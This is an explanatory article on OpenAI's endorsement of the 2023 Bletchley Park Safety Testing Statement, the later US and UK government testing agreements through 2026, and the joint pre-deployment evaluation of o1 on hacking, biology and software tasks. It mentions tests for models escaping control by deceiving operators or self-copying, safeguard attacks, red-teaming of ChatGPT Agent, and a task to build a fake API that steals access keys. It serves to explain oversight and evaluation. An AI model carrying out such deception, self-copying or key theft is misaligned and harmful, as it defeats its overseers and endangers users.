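# OpenAI and the Bletchley Park Safety Testing Statement

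## What did OpenAI endorse at Bletchley Park?

The Safety Testing Statement is a short document on testing advanced AI models, which the UK government published on 2 November 2023, at the end of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It lists ten countries, the European Union and ten AI companies, including OpenAI. The statement is separate from the Bletchley Declaration, a broader text on the risks of AI that only countries, including China, had agreed to the day before.

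The statement OpenAI endorsed at Bletchley Park falls short of an agreement to let governments test its models before release. Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister and the host of the summit, announced something much closer to such an agreement in a speech the same day. How much OpenAI appears to have agreed to therefore depends largely on whether one starts from the statement or the speech.

### Why governments wanted to test models

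A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. GO-Science, the UK government's science office, used much the same definition in 2023, when it covered mainly very large neural networks. Developers train such a model to predict the next word across millions or billions of documents, then adjust it with further training. They don't program each ability individually, so they have to find out afterwards what the model can do. In a discussion paper for the summit, the UK government conceded that the abilities of current models "may be greater than we have been able to assess".

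An evaluation is a structured test of a model, such as setting it a series of hacking challenges and recording how many it solves. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the country's new testing body, lists four areas for early evaluations. Testers would check whether a model helps people commit cybercrime or obtain weapons, and whether it harms society through bias or manipulation. They would attack its safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. They would also look for signs that it could escape human control, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself.

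Companies already ran tests like these on their own models, but nobody outside could verify the results. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a research team inside the UK government, warned that without a neutral tester the companies would be "marking their own homework". The government also argued that evaluations that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only a state can provide.

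The UK government had announced the Taskforce in April 2023, giving it an initial £100 million and modelling it on the country's Vaccine Taskforce. When its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, the responsible department employed one frontier AI researcher. Eleven weeks later the team included people from DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety groups. On 2 November, as the summit closed, the Taskforce became a permanent body, the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). It was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note in its *Fourth progress report*.

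### "Early or priority access"

In May 2023 Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), all three executives agreed there to give the British government access to their latest models before release. On 12 June, in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), Sunak announced that the three companies had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

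The phrase is vague. It gives no date for "early" access, and "priority" access could mean a place at the front of the queue for a model that is already on sale. Sunak said the purpose was to help build better evaluations and to understand the opportunities and risks of these systems. A company could serve that research purpose without making any release depend on what the researchers found.

Sunak's staff were still working out what the promise meant. TIME reported that the government had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details. Officials did not know whether the companies would move models to secure government computers or give them only a link to a model on company machines, where employees might watch the tests. A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) also found it unclear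 what the companies had pledged to share.

In September the Frontier AI Taskforce described the promise as one of "deep model access", which was more than Sunak had announced. The companies do not seem to have shared that view. On 29 September Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies’ Technology* (2023) reported, citing the Financial Times, that officials were still negotiating with OpenAI, DeepMind and others to examine the internal operations of their models. Developers worried about trade secrets and cyberattacks, and no rule required them to grant access. Britain requested the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but did not get them.

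The UK government asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). OpenAI (2023) responded a week before the summit with *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*. The company wrote that before it released GPT-4, outside experts had tested whether the model would help with weapons and hacking. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had also received early access to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources, and had found early versions ineffective at this.

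OpenAI was already familiar with pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders test a model before the public can use it, but it had brought in those outsiders itself. A board that it ran jointly with Microsoft approved the deployment of the most capable models. Third parties used those models through an API, which let them send inputs and read outputs without having the model itself, and only Microsoft received the weights. The copy of the submission kept by AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, does not mention testing by governments, even though OpenAI had promised the British government access four months earlier.

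### The text of the statement

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) opens with a list of participants. It lists the governments of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom, along with the European Union. The companies are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China is not listed, and Rappler reported that it stayed away on the second day and did not join the agreement on testing.

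According to the statement's opening sentence, the participants "recognised the importance" of bringing governments together with the developers in their countries to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. This falls well short of a promise to collaborate. The later verbs are similarly weak. Participants "acknowledged", "noted" and "welcomed" things, and at the end they "expressed the shared ambition" to put the outcomes into practice together. Their common objective was public trust in AI safety, which they would pursue at first through more testing and research.

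They first acknowledged that rigorous assessment of new models' risks, before and after deployment, is critical. This part of the statement doesn't say who should do the assessing. Three days earlier, the Frontier AI Taskforce had published almost the same sentence in its second progress report, but its version called for models to be "rigorously and independently assessed", while the summit's lacks "independently". That difference should not be given too much weight, because the statement mentions outside testing later, though as a job for governments.

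The statement has a separate clause on developers, who are responsible for finding technical ways to reduce risks and fix weaknesses. They must also "devise and conduct safety testing", using suitable methods such as evaluations and openness. Those who deploy or use the models share responsibility for safe use. The clause on developers is the statement's most specific passage on what a company like OpenAI should do. It does not require them to hand their models to anyone, so OpenAI could satisfy it by testing its own models, as it already did.

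Governments "recognise their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". Under this wording, a government could run the tests itself or make sure that a third party does. The tests should take place before and after deployment and look for harmful capabilities, especially those that affect national security, public safety or the wider health of society. The statement does not name more specific dangers, such as biological weapons, hacking or loss of control, all of which appear in the UK AISI's founding paper.

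The remaining clauses are hedged plans. Governments plan to invest in public testing capability "depending on their circumstances". They plan to share results, if they can do so safely, with other countries where people will use the model. They also plan to exchange staff and work towards common methods and, "in due course", common standards. The UK offered its new institute as its contribution, and the first milestone was to have evaluations ready for the models due out in 2024.

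The statement names no models and sets no deadline for providing them, no minimum length or type of access, and no penalty for a company that provides nothing. It also gives no government the power to stop a release. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records participants' suggestions that voluntary commitments would in time need a legal footing, and that some models should have to pass through "gates" before deployment, on the presumption that a model is dangerous until proven safe. Participants left these ideas for later summits. According to its founding paper, the new British institute "is not a regulator" and "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions", and its evaluations do not amount to a pass or fail.

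The document is a chair's statement, in which the UK, as host, gave its account of what a session had concluded. It carries no signatures, so it would be inaccurate to say OpenAI signed it, and "endorsed" is about the strongest word the document supports. The UK government's own wording was inconsistent. Its landing page for the statement, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), states that the same countries and industry leaders "have agreed to collaborate".

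### Models "developed within their countries"

The governments' role in external evaluation covers only frontier models "developed within their countries", in accordance with local law. OpenAI is an American developer, so on a plain reading the US government is responsible for seeing that outsiders test OpenAI's models. The US had just announced its own AI Safety Institute (US AISI).

The UK, as a country where people merely use those models, has a lesser place. It can collaborate with the American government and can hope to receive the results. The statement also leaves intact, in its phrase "without prejudice", the responsibility of such countries to protect their own citizens from critical risks. None of this bars the UK from testing an American model, or OpenAI from offering one. But a US company that wanted to deal first with a US institute could point to the text for support, and OpenAI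 did reach an agreement with the US AISI in August 2024. (The phrase is harder to apply to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and an American parent.)

This division of labour fits poorly with the promise OpenAI made directly to the UK in June 2023, which the statement does not mention.

### Sunak's "landmark agreement"

Sunak (2023) gave a bolder account in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*. He said that until then, only the companies developing new models had tested their safety. This was not quite right, because outside experts had helped test GPT-4. He said "like-minded governments and AI companies" had now reached "a landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release.

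In his speech, Sunak presented the statement's recognition as an agreement, and he said governments and companies "will" do what the statement described as a role governments were growing into. His largest addition was to say that the companies at the summit had agreed to "deepen the privileged access" Britain already had to their models. Quartz carried a report listing OpenAI among those companies. No clause in the statement has a company giving access to any government, let alone special access to the British one.

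Sunak may not have been inventing it. The Chair's Summary is also stronger than the statement. In it, the UK government wrote that the companies had agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, and welcomed their commitments to let the UK AISI test before deployment. Company leaders may well have given such assurances at the meeting. But the UK government wrote that document too, and its founding paper for the institute suggests that it did not yet have a firm commitment. In that paper, it told Parliament that the companies had pledged access to the Taskforce and that "we will seek that these companies will also provide access for the Institute".

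Reporters noticed the lack of detail. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) left open whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. Landi (2023) reported in *AI Safety Institute will make UK a 'global hub', Rishi Sunak says* that it was voluntary, and that Sunak thought binding requirements would probably be needed later. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Richard Marles, deputy prime minister of Australia, one of the participating governments, called voluntary commitments good but said they "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

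OpenAI's public contribution that day was small. The press release on the testing plan quotes Hassabis and Amodei but not Altman. In a separate UK government release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Altman welcomed the institute, saying it was "poised to make important contributions" to the science of measuring and evaluating frontier risks and that OpenAI looked forward to working with it. He did not mention access, unreleased models or the agreement that Sunak had just announced.

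Others nevertheless understood OpenAI to have made a promise. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that eight leading labs, including OpenAI, had "agreed to give several governments early access to their models". Critics later accused AI companies of breaking such a promise.

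## How did the endorsement become an agreement with the US government?

In August 2024, almost ten months after the summit, OpenAI signed an agreement to give the US government access to its major new models before release. Britain, which had hosted the summit and already had a team of testers, had struggled to get access to the models it thought the companies had promised.

### Britain waits for models

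One practical difficulty was that the Safety Testing Statement sets no time limit for tests, which matters to a company with a launch date to meet. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that AI companies were pressing the UK government to say how long its tests would take.

That spring Politico, citing four people close to the matter, reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without having let UK AISI test them first. Anthropic had not yet given access either, although its co-founder Jack Clark said it was working with the institute on how testing by governments might work. He called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the US AISI. Clegg did not speak for OpenAI,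 but his argument would suit any American developer. It was also compatible with the Safety Testing Statement, which tied each government's role to models developed in its own country.

The UK AI Security Institute gave a more positive account in *Our fourth progress report* (2024), published that May. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote of "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-deployment testing. He said the institute had already tested one frontier model before deployment, but he didn't name the model or its developer. "Engagement" could mean little more than talks, and the results the institute published that month came from tests of models that were already public. Its account and Politico's could both be true if one company had supplied a model and the others were still negotiating.

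A commenter on an online forum went further and wrote that people at UK AISI, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, had privately called Politico's story very wrong. According to the commenter, Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models before release, and the insiders could not say more because of secrecy about unreleased models. The claim is second-hand, and even if it is right, the other company may not have been OpenAI.

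*MPs on AI* (Rowe, 2024) summarises a report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which found that UK AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-deployment testing. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused and to report its justification. The finding lends Politico's story some support, though the MPs may have relied on the same press coverage.

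Anthropic worked with UK AISI to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, according to a post by Jack Clark quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024).

### Had OpenAI broken a promise?

The committee treated any refusal as a breach of what the companies had agreed at Bletchley Park. Its chair, Greg Clark, said the summit had produced an agreement that developers would submit new models to UK AISI. People who follow AI policy argued online about whether any such agreement existed.

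The more careful accusers conceded that the companies had not violated any specific written commitment. They inferred a spoken commitment from Sunak's speech and the government's press release, and argued that the companies had violated its spirit. Some had also heard from people in AI policy, including staff at UK AISI, that the companies had made commitments. They also asked why none of the companies had told reporters that Sunak had misdescribed the agreement, if he had.

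Others thought that the only agreement was the Safety Testing Statement, which did not bind anyone to anything specific. Sunak had an incentive to claim more success than he had achieved, and the companies probably stayed silent because they did not want to embarrass a prime minister whose officials they were still negotiating with. One participant replied that a company that knows a government is counting on its models has some duty to correct a false impression. That may be true, but failing to correct an impression is a different fault from breaking a promise.

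The accusers are probably right that Sunak received some kind of assurance, because his speech and the Chair's Summary both refer to one from the companies. The company's silence adds little evidence, since it had reason to keep quiet during negotiations whatever it had told him.

A breach is much harder to show, because no published version of the assurance covers every model or sets a date. The government still described access for UK AISI as something it would seek. A company that had not handed over a model by the following spring may have been slow, or may have preferred to wait for the American institute. Greg Clark's description of the agreement goes well beyond the text that OpenAI endorsed.

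OpenAI's June 2023 promise of "early or priority access" is a better ground for complaint than the Safety Testing Statement. If Politico was right, OpenAI was preparing less than a year later to release a model that British testers had not been able to examine. That would not prove a breach either, because the promise did not clearly cover every model.

### The August 2024 memorandum

On 29 August 2024 the US AISI announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Such memoranda are written agreements on how parties will work together. They usually have no legal force, and Jackson described these two as non-binding. The institute was part of NIST, the US standards agency, which had formally established it that February.

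According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The company and the institute would also jointly research how to evaluate a model's capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with UK AISI in suggesting safety improvements to OpenAI.

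The agreement was a real advance on the Safety Testing Statement because it was between a named company and a named institute and provided for access to models, but how much of an advance is hard to say. NIST's announcement does not define a "major" model or specify how long before release the institute would get it, and nothing in it suggests that the institute could delay a release. Altman described the deal more broadly, as "pre-release testing of our future models". The memoranda might settle some of this, but Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* reported that NIST would not share them because of "commercial sensitivities", and NIST does not appear to have released them since.

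The memorandum's connection to the Bletchley Park summit is indirect. NIST presented the agreements as building on President Biden's executive order on AI and on voluntary commitments that leading developers had made to his administration, and did not mention the summit. The clearest link is through Britain. In April 2024 the UK and US had agreed to develop safety tests together, which Jackson described as a way of upholding the commitments made at the summit. The plan for joint feedback also gave UK AISI a part in the American arrangement. Later that year the two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its December release.

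Altman wrote on X that OpenAI thought it important "for many reasons" that the testing happen "at a national level". The only reason he gave was that the US needed to continue to lead.

Jackson took the remark as a dig at SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models. The timing supports that reading. The State Assembly had passed the bill the day before NIST's announcement, and the state Senate approved it on the day of the announcement, leaving only the governor's signature. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all written to California lawmakers with concerns about it. The national arrangement Altman praised required less of OpenAI than the bill, since companies would have faced penalties for violating the bill but not for ignoring a memorandum. Altman could also have had good reasons to favour national testing, such as the federal government's access to expertise on weapons and hacking.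 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

### A new name and new terms

The memorandum remained in effect after the administration that negotiated it left office. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary under President Trump, announced that the US AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would stay within NIST and act as the industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing, according to NIST (2025).

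The priorities changed along with the name. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quoted Lutnick's instruction to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI would also look for malign foreign influence through US adversaries' AI systems. The participants at Bletchley Park had also wanted tests for harm to society, which Lutnick's list does not obviously cover.

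Testing nevertheless continued. According to a third-party summary of an OpenAI update, *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), CAISI got early access in July 2025 to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. CAISI used this access to study how the system was built, then attacked the released version and found new vulnerabilities.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, also disclosed that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed to Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under "updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

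CAISI again gave only an outline of the terms. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of the government can take part. Developers often supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but it did not say how many were of OpenAI's models. The 2024 announcement had given UK AISI a role in the feedback to OpenAI, but the 2026 announcement does not mention the institute.

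### The executive order and GPT-5.6 Sol

By then officials had grown worried about hacking. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws, an ability that malicious hackers could exploit. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on the oversight of advanced AI. According to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), the order set up a voluntary framework for the government to vet the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before public release.

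The government's role in the first OpenAI release after the order went well beyond testing. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its most powerful model at the time, and said that only a "small group of trusted partners" approved by the Trump administration could use it for now. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government individually approved each of the roughly 20 partners. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to an article in The Information cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026).

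OpenAI complied, but it objected more to the government choosing the customers than to a slow release. It said it did not want government control of access to "become the long-term default", and it expected to offer the model more widely within weeks. By its own assessment, Sol was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks and did not cross the company's risk threshold. But OpenAI also conceded that the model might pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools, and gave this as a reason for releasing it in phases.

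It is doubtful that OpenAI's cooperation was fully voluntary. The administration had not finished the framework when OpenAI restricted Sol, so the company was responding to a request rather than following a settled procedure. Earlier in June, its rival Anthropic had taken two new models offline, days after releasing them, to comply with a directive from Trump that barred foreign nationals from using them. OpenAI could in principle have refused the request, but after seeing this it had good reason to think that refusing would hurt the company.

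In July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models (reposted by ChinaTechNews.com as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration gave approvals for private companies' releases. That may be accurate in a narrow sense if officials approved customers rather than the release itself, though the difference is slight for a company selling a model.

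The 2024 memorandum was about letting government scientists examine a model, and UK AISI's founding paper explicitly disclaimed responsibility for release decisions. But the US government helped decide who could use Sol, although neither OpenAI nor the administration publicly cited a law that required the company to agree.

### GPT-6 and the British testers

The White House finished the framework by its August deadline. It covers tests of frontier models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, which are voluntary for the labs, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). As of 10 September, the White House had still not released the framework to the public, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

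OpenAI had begun a phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra a week earlier, on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). In its safety documentation for the model, OpenAI described stronger protections against harmful hacking and a programme of internal and external attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Because the framework is unpublished, it is hard to establish how officials applied it to Astra or whether they used the full 30 days.

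The best evidence on the GPT-6 models comes from a dispute over British access to new models. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg and that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official said that the US went first "because they're American companies" and that it had treated every new frontier model this way.

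Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connected the request to models that the two companies launched on 22 September, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If the official was right about the policy, the US expected to review those models before Britain saw them. This does not show that US testers finished a review before the launch, or that OpenAI did as the White House asked. Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute, but OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. UK AISI did test GPT-6 Astra at some point, since Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reported the results five days after Politico's story.

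The request extended the division of labour in the Safety Testing Statement beyond what the text says. The participants at Bletchley Park did not give a developer's home government the right to test first, let alone to make another government's testers wait.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy, so American developers could again give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the White House. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news from Reuters, which had received no immediate comment from OpenAI, Anthropic or Trump's representatives. By 1 December UK AISI had tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, which completed all 12 tests in the institute's hardest simulated network, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

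The American institute has changed its name again. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported that Trump signed an order at the end of September telling government departments to call AI "Super Intelligence". He also announced a "morally binding" pact in which technology companies agreed to work with external auditors, though they can apparently choose the auditors and need not publish the findings. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, attended the meeting before the announcement.

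CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI)*, its task is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The focus is still on hacking, biological risks and chemical weapons, as Lutnick set it in 2025. The center also assesses the systems of US adversaries, including for hidden backdoors, and is meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

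## What did the joint US–UK test of o1 do and find?

US AISI and UK AISI found that o1 performed about as well as models already on the market, except that it solved some cryptography challenges that the others could not. OpenAI had trained o1 to work through a problem in a long chain of reasoning before answering, and had offered a preview version since September 2024. The institutes tested the full model for a limited period before its release on 5 December. US AISI had access under the August memorandum.

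The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before the release but did not publish them until 18 December, almost two weeks after ChatGPT users got the model. The full account is a technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), and the institutes also wrote a shorter overview, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. OpenAI's system card for o1 (OpenAI, 2024), which reported the company's own safety tests at release, mentioned the institutes' tests but not their results.

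### How the institutes ran the tests

Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. They covered hacking, biology, and software and AI development. To judge what o1 would add to the abilities people could already get, they compared it with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o and with two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original from June 2024 and an upgrade from October. (The technical report announces three reference models and then lists four.)

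In many of the tests, the institutes ran o1 inside an agent scaffold, software that lets a model use tools and act in repeated steps. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the model's actions so far. The model replies with a command, such as a few lines of code. The scaffold runs the command on an isolated virtual computer, adds the output to the record and sends everything back to the model. This continues until the model finishes or runs out of time or messages. If the model writes a command in the wrong format, the scaffold can't run it, and the attempt may fail for a reason that has little to do with the model's ability.

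The early version of o1 that the institutes received had faults of this kind. Staff first tried it on a set of practice tasks, read the results and changed the prompts and software where something had gone wrong. They then ran the full tests, found that some faults remained, made more fixes using the practice tasks and ran everything again. They also gave o1 simple ways to recover from its errors.

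Specialists from two other US agencies, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, read transcripts of the hacking attempts and commented on how realistic the challenges were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

For most agent tasks, the institutes reported two scores. Pass@1 is a model's average success rate on a single attempt, and Pass@10 is the share of tasks it solves at least once in ten attempts. Pass@10 suits work such as hacking, where an attacker can easily see whether an attempt succeeded and keep trying.

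### Hacking: 18 challenges against 14

US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four professional-level hacking competitions. In each challenge, the model has to break into a system or decode something to find a hidden string of text, called a flag. Each model had ten attempts per challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt.

o1 solved 45% of the challenges at Pass@10, against 35% for the best reference models, o1-preview and the upgraded Sonnet, which tied. At Pass@1 its lead was smaller, about 35% against 30%. No model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

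o1's ten-point lead at Pass@10 amounts to four challenges, 18 against 14. US AISI and UK AISI gave standard errors of 8.0 points for o1's score and 7.6 for the runners-up. These indicate how far each score would typically shift with a different 40 challenges of the same sort. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of such tests, gives the formula for comparing two separate scores: square both standard errors, add them and take the square root. The result is about 11 points, more than the ten-point lead, so the lead could easily be luck.

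But the models all attempted the same challenges, and o1 solved every one that any of the others solved. Miller recommends using this information by comparing the models task by task. Each challenge scores +1 if only o1 solved it, −1 if only the runner-up did, and 0 otherwise. Against either runner-up, this gives four +1s and 36 zeros. The average is still 0.10, or ten points, but the standard deviation is only 0.3, and dividing by the square root of 39, as the institutes did, gives a standard error of about 5 points. The gap is now twice its standard error, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also reports that paired comparisons can detect much smaller differences than separate error bars can.

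Even this overstates the evidence somewhat, because the formula is unreliable when only four results differ. A cruder check assumes that the two models were equally good, so that each was equally likely to be the one that solved any of the four challenges. The chance that o1 would solve all four is then 1 in 16, and the chance that either model would solve all four is 1 in 8. This is only weak evidence that o1 was better.

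The individual challenges are more informative. Three of the four were cryptography challenges that no reference model solved, and o1 solved them in ten, three and one of its ten attempts. The ten successes are hard to put down to luck, since the four reference models failed that challenge 40 times between them. The single success is much weaker evidence, because a model with a one-in-ten chance per attempt will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. In a rerun, o1 could well have solved only 17 challenges. It probably had a new ability in some kinds of cryptography, but it is much less clear that it was better at hacking in general.

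OpenAI's own tests give another reason for doubt. OpenAI ran o1 on more than a hundred hacking challenges, with 12 attempts at each. It solved 13% of the university-level challenges and 13% of the professional-level ones, while o1-preview solved 25% and 16%. OpenAI attributed the difference largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions, and rated o1's hacking risk low.

### The British hacking tests

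UK AISI's results were less favourable to o1. The institute used 47 challenges. Fifteen came from a public competition, and its staff and outside experts wrote the other 32 privately, partly so that models would not have seen the answers in training. Expert reviewers rated each challenge's difficulty. The lowest level they used was "technical non-expert" (someone like a software engineer with little security knowledge), and the next was "cybersecurity apprentice" (someone with one to three years of professional experience).

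At the non-expert level, o1 scored 79% at Pass@10, against 90% for the upgraded Sonnet. o1 failed one non-expert challenge in all ten attempts, while both versions of Sonnet solved it once in ten attempts. The upgraded Sonnet also solved a challenge at the level above apprentice that o1 did not. In finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the closest match to what Cybench tests, o1 solved no challenges that the other models had not.

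The apprentice-level result is uncertain because the institutes published two different figures. The technical report's summary gives o1 46%, the same as the upgraded Sonnet, but the report's results section and the official overview give o1 36%. US AISI and UK AISI counted 13 challenges at this level, and six out of 13 is 46%, but no whole number out of 13 gives 36%. o1's apprentice-level score for finding vulnerabilities alone is also 36%, so someone may have copied that narrower figure into the wrong place.

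That explanation is plausible but not certain. The report also gives a score of 60% on three challenges, which is impossible if each counts only as solved or unsolved, so UK AISI may have weighted its challenges in a way it did not explain. US AISI and UK AISI updated the overview in February 2025, and it still gives 36%. Which figure is right matters little for the overall verdict, since ten points is only about one challenge in 13 and neither figure puts o1 ahead.

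The American and British results are compatible. o1's extra successes on Cybench were nearly all in cryptography, which is not among the nine skills UK AISI used to classify its challenges. Also, most of the differences in the British results were within the margin of error.

UK AISI also had people question o1-preview directly, and found that it could warn a user that a hacking technique might set off security alerts and advise on how to avoid them. UK AISI thought o1 could probably do the same. An automated challenge that checks only for a flag would not reveal this ability.

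### Biology

US AISI tested o1 on LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. It used five of the benchmark's eight categories, with 1,166 questions in total. Three categories cover work with DNA and protein sequences, multi-step gene cloning, and troubleshooting laboratory protocols. The other two test whether a model can read figures and tables in scientific papers. The benchmark's creators had collected answers from PhD-level biologists.

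Without tools, o1 did worse than the biologists in every category except reading tables. But the biologists could use software for the sequence and cloning questions, so US AISI also gave the models a programming environment with standard biology packages. This raised o1's score on sequence questions substantially, to near the experts' level. The tools alone made little difference on cloning questions, but o1 matched the experts when US AISI also had it answer each question 20 times and took its most frequent answer. There were only 33 cloning questions, so each was worth about three percentage points.

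Multiple-choice questions can overstate a model's ability, because it may rule out the wrong answers without being able to work out the right one. US AISI checked this by removing the options from 200 of the sequence questions. o1 and the reference models generally scored lower, although some of o1's errors were tiny, such as giving the length of a DNA fragment as 380 when the answer was 379.

These questions concern ordinary laboratory skills, and US AISI remained unsure what the scores implied about real-world risk. It suggested that watching people attempt laboratory tasks with the model's help would be a better test. OpenAI had tested for weapons risks more directly. It found that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and rated this a medium risk. It also found that o1 did not enable non-experts to create such a threat. UK AISI withheld its biology findings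 and gave no reason.

### Software and AI development

The institutes tested software skills partly because a model that can do AI research could speed up the development of other models, including harmful ones. US AISI used MLAgentBench, in which an agent has to improve the quality or speed of a machine learning program. A score of 0% means no improvement over the starting program (or a simple baseline), and 100% generally means matching the best human entry on a public leaderboard.

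o1 averaged 48%, against 49% for the best reference model. US AISI listed nine tasks, but its results table contains only eight, and the averages match those eight. The missing task is predicting house prices. The near-tie also conceals large differences between tasks. o1 scored 41% at making a language model run faster, where the next best model managed 14%, but it trailed o1-preview by 55% to 73% at identifying sea creatures in photographs.

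UK AISI used groups of agent tasks, just over half of which it had adapted from METR, a research non-profit. On software engineering, o1 had a Pass@1 score of 50%, compared with 67% for the upgraded Sonnet. On general reasoning, o1 scored 57% and o1-preview scored 58%. Both o1 and the upgraded Sonnet scored 2% on machine learning tasks, which could take a human expert hours.

The 17-point gap in software engineering is based on few tasks. UK AISI gave each group of tasks equal weight regardless of its size, so a group with a single task counted as much as a group of 28. That single task was to build a fake version of Anthropic's programming interface that steals users' access keys. o1 succeeded in three of its ten attempts and the upgraded Sonnet in six.

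### Did faulty tool use hold o1 back?

The most striking result in the British tests was on a group of tasks called Bugged Tools, in which the model has to answer questions using tools that may contain bugs and respond differently if it finds one. o1 scored 24% at Pass@1, against 73% for o1-preview. This group had 10,000 attempts, so chance cannot explain the gap.

o1-preview was an earlier model in the same series, so it would be odd if OpenAI had made the series this much worse at reasoning in three months. The known faults in tool-calling and formatting are a more likely cause. But the score does not settle the matter, because a model could call every tool correctly and still fail to notice the bugs.

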